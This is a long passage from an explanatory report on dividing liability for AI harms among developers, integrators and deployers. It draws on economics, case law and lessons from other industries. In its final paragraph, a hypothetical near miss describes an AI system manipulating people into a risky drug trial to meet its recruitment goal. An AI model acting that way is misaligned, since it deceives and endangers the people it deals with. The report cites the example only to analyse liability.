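A rule can combine strict liability for the developer with negligence for the other two firms. Shavell shows that when both an injurer and a victim should take care, strict liability works well if the injurer escapes liability when the victim was careless. In the triage case, the developer would pay for every accident unless the integrator or the hospital had been careless, in which case the careless firm would pay. The developer would test, because it expects to pay $300,000 if it does ($200,000 for testing plus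 the remaining $100,000 of expected harm) and $500,000 if it doesn't. The integrator and the hospital would take care so that they aren't liable. The firms would pay the patients' losses exactly once, and no court would have to judge the developer's testing. Holmström's result doesn't rule this out, because the court can observe what two of the three firms did.

The combination works only if courts can assess the care taken by every firm but one. If they couldn't assess the integrator's checks either, the integrator would skip them and the total would be $650,000. The developer would also have a reason to accuse its customers of carelessness after every accident, making cases longer and more expensive.

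Negligence has two other defects. First, careful firms decide how much to sell without counting the harm they still cause. In the triage case, the firms pay $370,000 between them, so they would keep selling a product worth $400,000 to its users even though its true cost is $470,000. Shavell thinks this matters mainly for activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting. It may matter less for a well-tested triage product than for an AI agent with broad access to other people's computers.

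The other defect comes from the "but for" test of causation. If only the developer is careless, its testing would have prevented eight in ten accidents, so patients can show that its carelessness probably injured them. If all three firms are careless, the developer's testing would have prevented only four accidents in ten, the integrator's checks three, and the hospital's review two. Each figure is below half, so nobody is liable, as in the example with the two 40% chances, and no firm gains by becoming careful alone. The rule can therefore sustain an industry where every firm is careless as well as one where every firm is careful. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* warns more generally that the "but for" test can distort incentives when several parties cause harm. Courts would avoid the careless outcome in this example if they accepted proof of a material contribution.

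### What joint and several liability changes

If all three firms can pay, each ends up bearing the same share under joint and several liability as under several liability, because a firm that pays the patients more than its share can recover the excess from the others. So when strict liability is split into equal thirds, the hospital is still the only firm that spends on safety.

Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) reach the same conclusion in *Joint Tortfeasors* for two companies that dump waste at one site, where each extra unit does more damage than the last. The companies are strictly liable and pay in proportion to what they dumped. They dump too much under both rules, because the other company pays for part of the damage from each extra load.

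Joint and several liability matters when a liable firm is bankrupt or cannot be found, because the other liable firms then bear its share instead of the patients. As *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains, one wrongdoer in effect insures another. This can also affect safety spending. If the developer and the hospital expect the integrator to disappear, each expects to pay half the loss instead of a third. Testing would then save the developer exactly the $200,000 it costs. The rule also gives a developer a reason to check whether an integrator is financially sound before selling to it.

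The choice of rule matters more under negligence. Suppose the integrator and the hospital are careful, the developer isn't, and a court attributes a third of the loss to each because all three contributed to the product. Under several liability, the patients can't collect the two careful firms' shares. The developer expects to pay only a third of $500,000, or $167,000. Testing costs more than that, so it doesn't test. Under joint and several liability, it would expect to pay the full $500,000 and would test. Kornhauser and Revesz prove more generally that, with solvent firms and the right standard of care, negligence leads everyone to take proper care under joint and several liability but not under several liability.

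But much depends on how the court splits the loss. In Kornhauser and Revesz's model, companies split it according to how much waste each dumped. If a court instead splits it by fault, as many American states do, a careful firm owes nothing and the developer pays everything under either rule.

### Making every firm pay the whole loss

Charging each firm the full $10 million for an accident would also make all three act. Testing then saves the developer $400,000, checking saves the integrator $300,000, and the review saves the hospital $200,000. Nobody has to observe how careful each firm was. But an accident costs the firms $30 million in total, although the patients lost only $10 million.

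The overcharge can drive useful products off the market. Even when all three firms are careful, they expect to pay $300,000 in damages on top of $370,000 for care, so they would withdraw a product worth $600,000 to its users, although its true cost is $470,000. The rule also rewards firms for merging, since a merged firm would pay for each accident once. A hospital that did everything right would owe $10 million for the developer's mistake.

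Cooter and Porat (2004), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, propose charging each party for all the harm above a target and none of the harm below it. In their example, five factories put 600 units of pollution into a river. A regulator can measure the total but can't prove how much came from each factory. It sets a target of 500 and makes every factory pay for the whole excess of 100. A factory that cuts its pollution by a unit saves the full charge for that unit, so the factories bring the total down to 500 and then owe nothing. Because they don't pay for the pollution that remains, too many factories will open, so Cooter and Porat suggest a tax on opening one.

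Pollution is easier to measure this way than rare accidents. Suppose 100 hospitals use the triage product, every firm is careful, and each hospital has a 1% chance of an accident in a given year. The natural target would be one accident a year. But if the accidents are independent, two or more will happen in about 26% of years, and every firm would then pay heavily for bad luck. The proposal suits frequent small errors better, such as urgency levels that a nurse later corrects.

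*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell 2019) has the extra money go to the state. Suppose two self-driving cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the crash costs $50,000. If each manufacturer compensates the other car's owner, it will recover the money by charging its own customers a fee per mile. Each owner then pays for $25,000 of damage through the fee and is compensated for their own loss. They treat a crash as costing $25,000, as they would if there were no liability, and demand too little safety. If the manufacturers pay the state instead, each owner bears both the fee and their own loss, and so takes the full $50,000 into account.

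Patients don't buy the triage product, so this result doesn't apply directly, and few people would accept a rule that left patients without compensation. But the state could take only the amount above the patients' loss. Each of the three firms could pay the patients a third of the loss, and a regulator could fine each firm the other two-thirds, so that each bears the full loss. The regulator would be Holmström's outsider, who doesn't balance the budget.

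Such a scheme also has to allow for firms that fear large losses. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmström's solution works for members who care only about averages but not, in general, for members who dislike risk. A "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when results are bad, sometimes does better. The spared member receives the money collected from the others, so in the triage case one of the three firms would profit from the accident, which a legislature would be very unlikely to accept.

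### Coase and the firms' own bargains

Firms can also bargain to change how a court has divided liability between them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would agree on the cheapest way to avoid harm, whoever the law made liable.

Suppose the developer alone is liable. The hospital's review would save the developer $200,000 and cost the hospital $50,000, so both gain if the developer pays the hospital any amount in between to do it. The developer can also pay the integrator between $120,000 and $300,000 to run its checks. All three parties then take their precautions, and the total falls from $800,000 to $470,000. The result would be the same if the integrator or the hospital were liable instead. Calabresi concluded that when a court can't tell who could best avoid an accident, it should hold liable the party that can most easily bargain with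 the others.

Bargaining can correct a bad division of the loss among the firms, but only if at least one of them is liable. Otherwise, the patients would have to pay the firms to be careful, and a woman can't negotiate with a software company while she is having a heart attack.

The remaining difficulties come from missing information. A hospital that hasn't seen the vendors' test results can't tell how much its review is worth to the developer.

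Even fully informed firms have to check that they get what they paid for. The hospital could take the developer's money and merely have someone sign a form every month. The developer could protect itself by making the hospital pay part of any loss, but the two firms would then be sharing the loss again, which would recreate Holmström's problem within their contract. The three firms could instead promise to give $10 million each to a charity after any accident. But once an accident happened, they would all be better off cancelling the promise, and nobody else could stop them.

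Some kinds of care are fairly easy to check. When the triage product runs on the developer's servers, the developer could require a record of how often nurses overrule it, and charge less to hospitals whose nurses overrule it when they should. It is harder to write a contract about how thoughtfully a hospital trains its nurses.

An indemnity clause can also undo a good liability rule. The law may make the developer strictly liable because nobody can observe its testing. But if the contract requires the integrator to indemnify the developer, the developer again has no reason to test unless the integrator can verify the testing.

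### When upstream liability is passed on in fees

The most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to AI supply chains is Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, an October 2026 paper. In its model, one developer sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on making the model safer, for instance by collecting training data.
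2. Each firm bargains with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much more to spend on safety for its own version.
4. The firms compete for customers.

At first, only the downstream firms pay when the model causes harm. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because those firms will pay more for a model that exposes them to less liability. But bargaining splits that extra value, so the developer receives only part of it and may invest too little. The downstream firms would gain as a group by paying for more safety, but they don't, because each negotiates its own fee. A dollar the developer spends on safety protects every customer at once, so the losses from spending too little add up across all of them.

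A downstream firm that has fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Tsoy finds that this competition generally leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But adding competitors also reduces each firm's profits and its safety spending. When the developer invests more in safety, the downstream firms spend less, though the combined total never falls.

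Tsoy then makes the developer liable. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer, spending on safety doesn't change. The developer raises its fees to cover the damages it now expects to pay, and everyone's profits stay the same.

New liability, on top of what the firms already pay, can raise or lower spending. In the model, the incentive to invest is proportional to two things multiplied together: the margin left after costs that no safety work can reduce, and the cost of accidents that safety work can reduce. Suppose the most any customer would pay for a unit is $1, the margin is 50 cents and the reducible cost is 1 cent. The product is 50 × 1 = 50. Two kinds of new liability have opposite effects:

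- **Mostly preventable harm.** The liability adds half a cent of reducible cost and 1 cent of irreducible cost. The product becomes 49 × 1.5 = 73.5, so the incentive is 47% stronger.
- **Mostly unpreventable harm.** The liability adds a tenth of a cent of reducible cost and 10 cents of irreducible cost. The product becomes 40 × 1.1 = 44, so the incentive is 12% weaker.

The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is a serious argument against broad upstream liability, because it means a rule meant to make AI safer might reduce spending on safety. Damages for accidents that the developer can't prevent work like a tax on the product. Firms sell less of it, and a safety improvement is worth less to them when it applies to fewer sales.

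But lower spending doesn't necessarily mean more harm. If a product injures people however well its makers design it, selling less of it can reduce injuries, as Shavell argues about blasting. Tsoy notes a similar effect when the model includes direct harm to consumers. The argument also has little force against liability for missed heart attacks in women without chest pain, because a developer and an integrator can do a lot to prevent those misses.

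The finding that splitting existing liability changes nothing depends on the firms being able to bargain over safety. In the version with upstream liability, the developer and each firm negotiate the firm's safety spending as well as the fee, so the developer can insist on a minimum. This is close to Coase's world, where contracts are easy to make. If the integrator can't tell whether the developer tested its model, or the developer can't tell whether the hospital reviews its nurses' work, they can't bargain over it and the division of liability matters again. The finding is therefore compatible with Holmström's work, which implies that splitting a loss weakens everyone's incentives.

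A firm that passes on the cost of its liability can still have a reason to take care. Suppose the developer in the triage case is liable for every accident and the other two firms are careful. It expects to pay $500,000 in damages if it doesn't test and $100,000 if it does. If it has already agreed a fixed fee with the integrator, it keeps the $400,000 that testing saves in damages. A fee can also give customers along the chain a reason to take care if careful customers pay less, as they may for insurance. A flat fee doesn't do that, because a careless hospital pays the same as a careful one.

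Tsoy also models direct regulation and finds that minimum safety standards, whether for the developer or for the firms downstream, never reduce total spending on safety. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with a single downstream firm, weak regulation could backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and bargaining. Standards that are too strict could still drive the developer out of the market or persuade firms not to use AI. A subsidy for the developer's safety work would avoid that and make up for what the developer isn't paid through bargaining, but taxpayers would fund it.

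No one has checked any of this against data on what AI companies spend. Tsoy assumes that the downstream firms are all alike, that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and that more safety data makes accidents steadily rarer, and excludes catastrophic risks. The model also assumes that whoever owes damages can pay them, which a small integrator facing a $10 million loss probably couldn't. It is most useful for showing which facts would settle an argument about upstream liability: how much of the harm the developer could prevent, and whether its customers can tell if it tried.

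## Firms too small to pay, and what other industries show

Suppose the law makes the integrator alone strictly liable for the triage product, and the integrator is a start-up with $1 million in assets. Checks costing $120,000 would still cut the risk of a $10 million loss by 3 percentage points. But the integrator can't pay more than it has, so the checks reduce its expected liability by only $30,000 (3% × $1 million), and it skips them.

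It has no reason to pay the other firms to be careful either. The developer's testing would cost $200,000 and save it only $40,000, and the hospital's review would cost $50,000 and save it only $20,000. So nobody takes precautions, and the expected harm stays at $1 million, the same as if no one were liable. If the harm occurs, twenty patients each lose $500,000 and receive $50,000.

A party is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a party takes too little care and also does things that cause more harm than they are worth. For example, an integrator that expects to pay only $100,000 in damages for a product that causes $1 million of expected harm can make money on it even if it is worth only $200,000 to its users.

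Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, because a careful firm then owes nothing. If the other two firms are careful, the integrator needs $4 million in assets under strict liability before its checks pay for themselves. Under negligence it needs $3 million, because the checks free it from liability for the whole remaining 4% risk, not only the 3 points they remove. This ranking assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite ranking when care costs money, as the integrator's checks do, so the ranking is a poor basis for choosing between the two rules.

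The integrator has little reason to buy insurance. If all three firms are careful, the risk is 1% and a fair premium for $10 million of cover is $100,000. Without insurance, the integrator expects to pay only $10,000. Nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that otherwise fall on patients.

### Limited liability

A start-up usually doesn't intend to be judgment-proof, but a rich company can arrange to be. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose what they invested in it but don't owe its debts, so people can buy shares in many companies without watching how each one is run. The same rule protects an owner that is itself a company. A large vendor could put the triage product in a subsidiary with $1 million to keep injured patients from collecting from the rest of its money.

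Courts sometimes make the owner pay, which is called *piercing the corporate veil*, if the owner has abused the corporate form, for instance by committing fraud or ignoring the formalities that keep the two companies separate. Parent companies normally appoint a subsidiary's directors, set its targets and approve its budget, and doing so generally isn't enough for a court to pierce the veil. A vendor with good lawyers can therefore probably keep its triage subsidiary legally separate.

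A firm can also hand dangerous work to a contractor. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, recount how Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone in 1973 and gave the job to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed a fine of $3.8 million against Life Sciences, which by then was worth $32. The arrangement didn't fully protect Allied, which a court fined millions of dollars for its own discharges of Kepone into the James River.

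### Do firms really move danger to companies that can't pay?

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour across the American economy. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, by which time the company responsible may no longer exist. Liability for such diseases expanded in the early 1970s. Using data on small companies entering each industry between 1967 and 1980, they linked this expansion to substantial shifts in the rate of entry into risky sectors, and concluded that large firms were probably spinning off their dangerous work.

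But they counted small firms and didn't observe large ones moving work to them. Hamilton's *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (1998) showed that the number of small firms could grow even if every company could pay its debts. If new liability rises steeply with a firm's output, the most efficient size for a firm falls. Existing firms shrink, and new ones enter to supply the rest of the market.

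Alberini and Austin compared American states, 27 of which imposed strict liability for cleaning up hazardous waste in 1987, and 40 by 1995. They found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills once they allowed for the fact that states with worse spills were more likely to adopt it. A simple comparison of states doesn't show this reduction. The researchers also found signs that small firms responded differently from large ones. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number didn't necessarily grow. Risky work may therefore move to existing small firms, which a count of new firms would miss.

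The best evidence on parent companies comes from a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*. Before then, federal courts in some regions made a parent pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. Courts elsewhere usually required grounds for piercing the corporate veil. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. The decision gave parents in the first group of regions more protection and changed little for parents elsewhere.

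Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using EPA records of toxic emissions. Their sample had 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. After the decision, the newly protected plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes. Output and employment didn't measurably change, so the plants were polluting more to make the same amount. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's theory predicts.

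Companies report these emissions themselves, and nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution. Akey and Appel also acknowledge that the EPA may have pursued nearly insolvent subsidiaries less after the decision, which would explain some of the increase. Still, the comparison is much more convincing than a count of small firms. The effect is modest, perhaps because other federal rules on toxic waste still applied. An AI subsidiary may face fewer such rules.

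*Bestfoods* has the same awkward effect as the law on component suppliers. A parent risks liability if it sends its own engineers to run a subsidiary's plant, but not if it only approves the budget.

### Texas makes its drillers post bonds

An oil well needs plugging at the end of its life, or it may leak into groundwater. If the owner has gone bankrupt, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state has to deal with it. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, a guarantee that money will be available if the producer doesn't meet its obligations. A producer could buy the bond from a private company. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) explains that this company would charge more if the producer was financially weak or had a poor safety record.

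The rule applied to each producer when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened. The share of producers leaving the industry jumped among small firms and hardly moved among the largest:

| Size of producer | Left in the year before | Left as the rule took effect | Left in the year after |
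|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest 80% of firms produced about 5% less, and most of that lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Departing firms left 65% fewer orphan wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter, and blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69%.

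The blowout figure is the least certain. Blowouts are rare, and Boomhower couldn't reliably match them to particular firms (*Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*). Comparing Texas with neighbouring Louisiana reduces the drop to 51%. He also measured violations and blowouts from the month the law passed, before any producer needed the new bond, so some of the improvement may have other causes. But the other rules Texas changed at the time were mostly procedural, and the pattern in the table is hard to explain without the bond.

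A bond that is too small leaves the old incentive in place. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) followed wells in four states and found that owners often sell low-revenue wells to firms with lower revenue. Transferred wells go on producing similar amounts but are less likely to be plugged. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) puts the difference at 5 percentage points. Plugging a typical well costs $22,000 to $180,000, often more than the guarantee the state requires. Some buyers may simply operate wells at lower cost. To address the problem, Utah requires larger guarantees from companies with larger future clean-up costs, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

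AI companies could make similar sales. A vendor that no longer wanted to maintain an old triage product could sell it, along with its hospital customers, to a company with almost no assets. A rule about financial cover would have to apply to the buyer from the day of the sale.

### Nuclear power: one party pays

*Channelling* places all liability for a kind of harm on one party. International treaties do this for nuclear accidents by making the plant's operator liable and protecting its suppliers. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 achieves much the same result through insurance, because the operator's cover also pays for anyone else who is liable, including the reactor's designer.

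The cover has two layers. The operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress has to decide whether to pay the remaining victims.

Channelling makes claims simple. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the insurers opened an office nearby and began paying families' evacuation costs within days. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. The victims didn't have to work out whether the operator, the reactor's designer or the maker of a valve was at fault.

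The accident also shows a weakness of channelling. In 1977 a valve stuck open at an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the staff cut back the emergency cooling too soon. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that cutting it back too soon could be disastrous at another plant. The warning hadn't reached the operators at Three Mile Island when the same kind of valve stuck there and they made the same mistake. A supplier that knows it won't pay the victims has less reason to make sure such a warning arrives.

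The second layer gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, because they all pay for a large accident. American operators do inspect each other's plants, through an institute they founded after Three Mile Island. But they also work under strict federal licensing, and no American accident has come close to the limit, so nobody can tell how much of their safety record is due to liability.

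Channelling suits nuclear power because the operator runs the whole plant and employs engineers who can question a supplier. A small clinic that uses the triage product has neither that control nor that expertise. Channelling AI liability to deployers would therefore put the loss on a firm that often can't see or control the risk. Channelling it to the developer would put the loss on a firm with more money, but the integrator and the hospital would then be shielded from liability and have less reason to pass on a warning.

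### Superfund: many parties pay

The federal law on polluted sites, known as Superfund, does nearly the opposite. Since 1980 it has made many parties liable, including a site's current owner, the companies whose waste is there and some of the firms that transported it. Liability is strict and usually joint and several, and it applies even to waste that companies dumped legally before the law existed.

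The rule works well for finding somebody to pay, but a party that pays has a strong reason to pursue the others. Claims name nearly a dozen defendants on average. Those defendants then sue further companies, and all of them turn to their insurers. Acton and Dixon of the research organisation RAND reported in 1992 that 88% of what insurers had spent on Superfund went to lawyers and other dispute costs rather than cleanup. For very large industrial companies, the figure was 21%.

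Even this rule can't make a firm pay more than it has. Akey and Appel put the average clean-up cost at $43 million and cite claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of each claim.

Joint and several liability for AI would probably cause fewer disputes than Superfund did over old events and old insurance policies. Many Superfund cases concerned barrels buried decades earlier and policies written before anyone foresaw the law. AI firms have recent contracts and could keep logs, and a new law could apply only to future harm. However, one patient's claim is far smaller than the cost of a polluted site, so legal costs could be a larger share of it. If three firms each spend $100,000 arguing about who should pay a $500,000 loss, their combined costs equal 60% of the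 loss.

### Insurance, assets or a richer partner

There are several ways to make the $1 million integrator act as if it could pay for the whole $10 million loss. The table gives what its $120,000 checks would be worth to it under each:

| Rule | What the checks save the integrator |
|---|---|
| No requirement | $30,000 |
| It must own at least $4 million | $120,000 or more |
| It must insure the full loss, and the insurer can verify the checks | $300,000 |
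| It must insure the full loss, and the insurer can't verify them | Nothing |

Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. The premium then falls by $300,000 if the integrator does its checks, and by another $400,000 if the developer tests its model, so the integrator has a reason to pay for that testing. An integrator that can't afford the premium out of its sales is probably selling a product that isn't worth its risk.

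If the insurer can't see the integrator's checks, insurance reduces the integrator's incentive to do them, because the premium is the same either way. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that even partial cover can reduce care. Someone with $200,000 who might owe $1 million would lose everything in an accident, with or without $500,000 of cover, but if the cover costs $30,000, buying it leaves them only $170,000 to lose.

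A *minimum asset requirement* doesn't have this defect, since the firm's own money remains at stake. But it shuts out small firms regardless of how useful or careful they are. Shavell shows that the best minimum is always below the full harm, because a firm whose assets almost cover the harm already has nearly the right incentives. For the triage integrator, $4 million would be enough, and requiring $10 million would exclude more start-ups without making the checks more likely.

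The law could also make a *parent or supplier* pay whatever the integrator can't. If the developer had to cover the other $9 million, the integrator's checks would save the developer $270,000. The developer would then gain by requiring the checks, or even paying for them, as long as it could verify that the integrator had done them properly. Developers might refuse to sell to small integrators, which would protect patients from some bad products and large integrators from competition. Treating linked firms as one business would have a similar effect within a corporate group.

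Regulators can also require the checks directly, which works even on a firm with no money, if they know which checks to require.

### Insurers and AI in 2026

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it, and in 2026 many were trying to limit what they covered. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a company's general liability policy if they arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, had already drafted an exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. An integrator with the Verisk exclusion in its policy might have no cover for the missed heart attacks, and its patients would again have to share its $1 million.

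Other insurers saw a market and began selling cover for AI. Munich Re insures against AI models that perform worse than promised, and Armilla, a Canadian company, offers similar policies with backing from Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard. These products matter for safety because the insurer examines the system before setting the price. In Texas, the companies selling bonds could look at years of a driller's violations, but a new AI product has no such record, and the developer may replace the underlying model before the product builds one up.

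Insurers also worry about many losses happening at once. Suppose one insurer covers 100 hospitals that use the triage product, and each has a 1% chance of a $10 million loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and $50 million is enough in more than 99.9% of years. If they all come from one fault in the developer's model, the average is still $10 million a year, but about once in a hundred years the insurer owes $1 billion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

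Insurers have abandoned a new market before. *Environmental risk management through insurance* reports that at least a dozen companies were selling pollution cover by 1983, three years after Superfund became law, with a pool of more than 40 others sharing the risk. By the end of 1984, London's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had pulled out. About eight companies worldwide still sold the cover, and only two would insure a chemical plant. If insurers withdrew from AI in the same way after a legislature had made cover compulsory, even careful small integrators would have to close.

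A second layer of coverage like the nuclear industry's, with every large developer contributing after the event, could pay for a rare year with $1 billion in losses. The developers would then have a financial reason to inspect each other's models. Nuclear operators accept such inspections partly because they seldom compete for the same customers. AI developers do compete for the same customers, and they keep the details of how they train their models secret from each other.

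## Enterprise liability

A fund that charges every large AI developer after a disaster would make most of them pay for harm they didn't cause. Lawyers call several rules with a similar effect *enterprise liability*. One makes a business pay for the accidents typical of its activity, whether or not it was careless. Another treats linked companies as a single business. A third makes a whole industry pay when nobody can tell which member caused the harm.

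### The bottle that exploded

The classic argument for making a business pay for harm it causes even when it was careful comes from the California Supreme Court's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand, severing nerves and muscles. A history of the case, also titled *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, reports that workers' compensation paid her $42.60, which didn't cover her medical bills and lost wages. A jury then awarded her $2,900 from the bottling company. She couldn't show what the company had done wrong, so the court relied on *res ipsa loquitur* and inferred negligence from the explosion.

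Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win, but thought manufacturers should be liable for injuries from defective products even if they weren't negligent. Sugarman (2020) calls his arguments "highly pragmatic". Manufacturers can foresee some hazards and stop others from recurring, which the public can't. An injury may be "an overwhelming misfortune" for one person, while a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. An injured person also knows too little about the factory to refute evidence that the company was careful. Juries could already find against a company despite such evidence, so Traynor thought the courts were imposing liability without negligence and should do so openly.

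Under Traynor's rule, a manufacturer would pay even if the flaw came from a supplier's part and no inspection could have revealed it. Applied to AI, the rule would make an integrator pay for a hidden flaw in the developer's model. When Traynor wrote, a customer could claim against the shop, which could then recover its loss from the wholesaler or the manufacturer. Traynor called this "needlessly circuitous" and wanted the injured person to be able to sue the manufacturer directly.

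California adopted strict product liability in 1963 and most other states followed, but claimants still have to prove a defect. Proving one is fairly easy when one bottle is cracked and the others aren't. Copies of software are identical, so an AI error usually has to count as a design defect. Since the 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, many courts have required claimants who allege a design defect to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, imagines a pedestrian who darts in front of a driverless car that needs 15 feet to stop. She would need an engineer to show that the car could have stopped in 12 feet, and probably an economist to show that the improvement was worth its cost. Strict product liability can therefore be nearly as hard to use as negligence in AI cases.

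### Paying because you benefit

Most of Traynor's case is about reducing injuries and insuring against them. The legal philosopher Gregory Keating defends enterprise liability on grounds of fairness, notably in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (1997). Under negligence, a careful business keeps the profits of a risky activity and leaves the cost of its accidents with whoever gets hurt. Keating thinks the people who gain from the activity should share that cost. A loss that would ruin one person is small when a firm spreads it among its owners and customers.

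An American appeals court had reasoned similarly in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning to his ship at night, turned some wheels on the wall of a floating dry dock and flooded it. Judge Henry Friendly doubted that making the government pay would lead to better precautions, but held it liable because an enterprise should answer for accidents "characteristic of its activities".

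Fairness and deterrence usually favour the same rule, but they differ when nobody can prevent an accident. Making a firm pay for such an accident does not improve its precautions, though on Keating's view the firm should still pay. Fairness and deterrence can also conflict over how firms divide a loss. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for the triage product, and the integrator passes $40,000 of that to the developer. If the two vendors share a patient's $500,000 loss in proportion to what they earn, the developer pays 20%, or $100,000. But in the earlier example of the three firms' precautions, the developer had no reason to test its model unless it bore at least half the loss.

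### Linked companies and whole industries

In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi ran over a pedestrian. The fleet's owner had split it among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court distinguished between treating the ten companies as one business, which would let the victim collect from all of them, and making the owner pay personally. The court rejected the claim against the owner personally as the victim had presented it.

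American courts use a similar doctrine, *common enterprise*, against groups of companies that defraud consumers. According to Vladeck, the courts look for signs such as common control, shared offices and officers, mixed funds and joint advertising. A vendor that put its triage product in a $1 million subsidiary might show several of these signs, but an independent developer, integrator and hospital would show none.

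Industry-wide liability comes from *Hall v. E. I. Du Pont de Nemours & Co., Inc* (1972), a federal decision about eighteen accidents in which blasting caps injured children. The children's lawyers blamed the industry for putting no warnings on individual caps. LexPlug's *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc* explains that the explosions destroyed any markings, so the children couldn't identify the manufacturers. Judge Jack Weinstein let the children sue the manufacturers and their trade association together. As LexPlug summarises the rule, a small group of producers that jointly controls a risk through a trade association can be jointly liable, and each producer must then prove that it didn't make the cap.

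*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved a larger industry. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she couldn't tell which of about 200 manufacturers had supplied it. California's Supreme Court thought the rule in *Hall* didn't suit an industry with so many companies. Instead, it let her sue manufacturers that had together sold a substantial share of the drug. Each was liable for a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

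The triage patient knows which hospital treated her and which product it used, so she would seldom need either decision. She might need *Sindell* if the integrator sent its requests to three developers' models and kept no record of which one handled her case. If the models handled 60%, 30% and 10% of requests, the developers would owe $300,000, $150,000 and $50,000. But DES was the same drug whoever made it, whereas one AI model may make far more errors than another. Requiring the integrator to keep the record would be better.

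### Tigers, dynamite and frontier AI

None of these rules requires the business to be unusually dangerous. A separate rule covers *abnormally dangerous activities*, such as blasting or keeping a tiger, which are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. Whoever carries on such an activity pays for the foreseeable harm that results from the danger.

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat the development of frontier AI in the same way. In a negligence case over a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In a case against an AI developer, it would probably ask whether the developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood. If someone then bypassed the model's safeguards and used it for a huge internet scam,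 the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

Vladeck supports strict liability for the opposite reason. Driverless cars will probably be much safer than human drivers, so they can't qualify as abnormally dangerous, but people reasonably expect such advanced machines not to fail. Both arguments can be right, because a finished product can be safer than the person it replaces even if training the most powerful models creates new dangers.

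Some disasters would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Weil proposes addressing these with punitive damages after a near miss, a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. An example of a near miss is an AI system that manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial because it can't recruit enough of them honestly.

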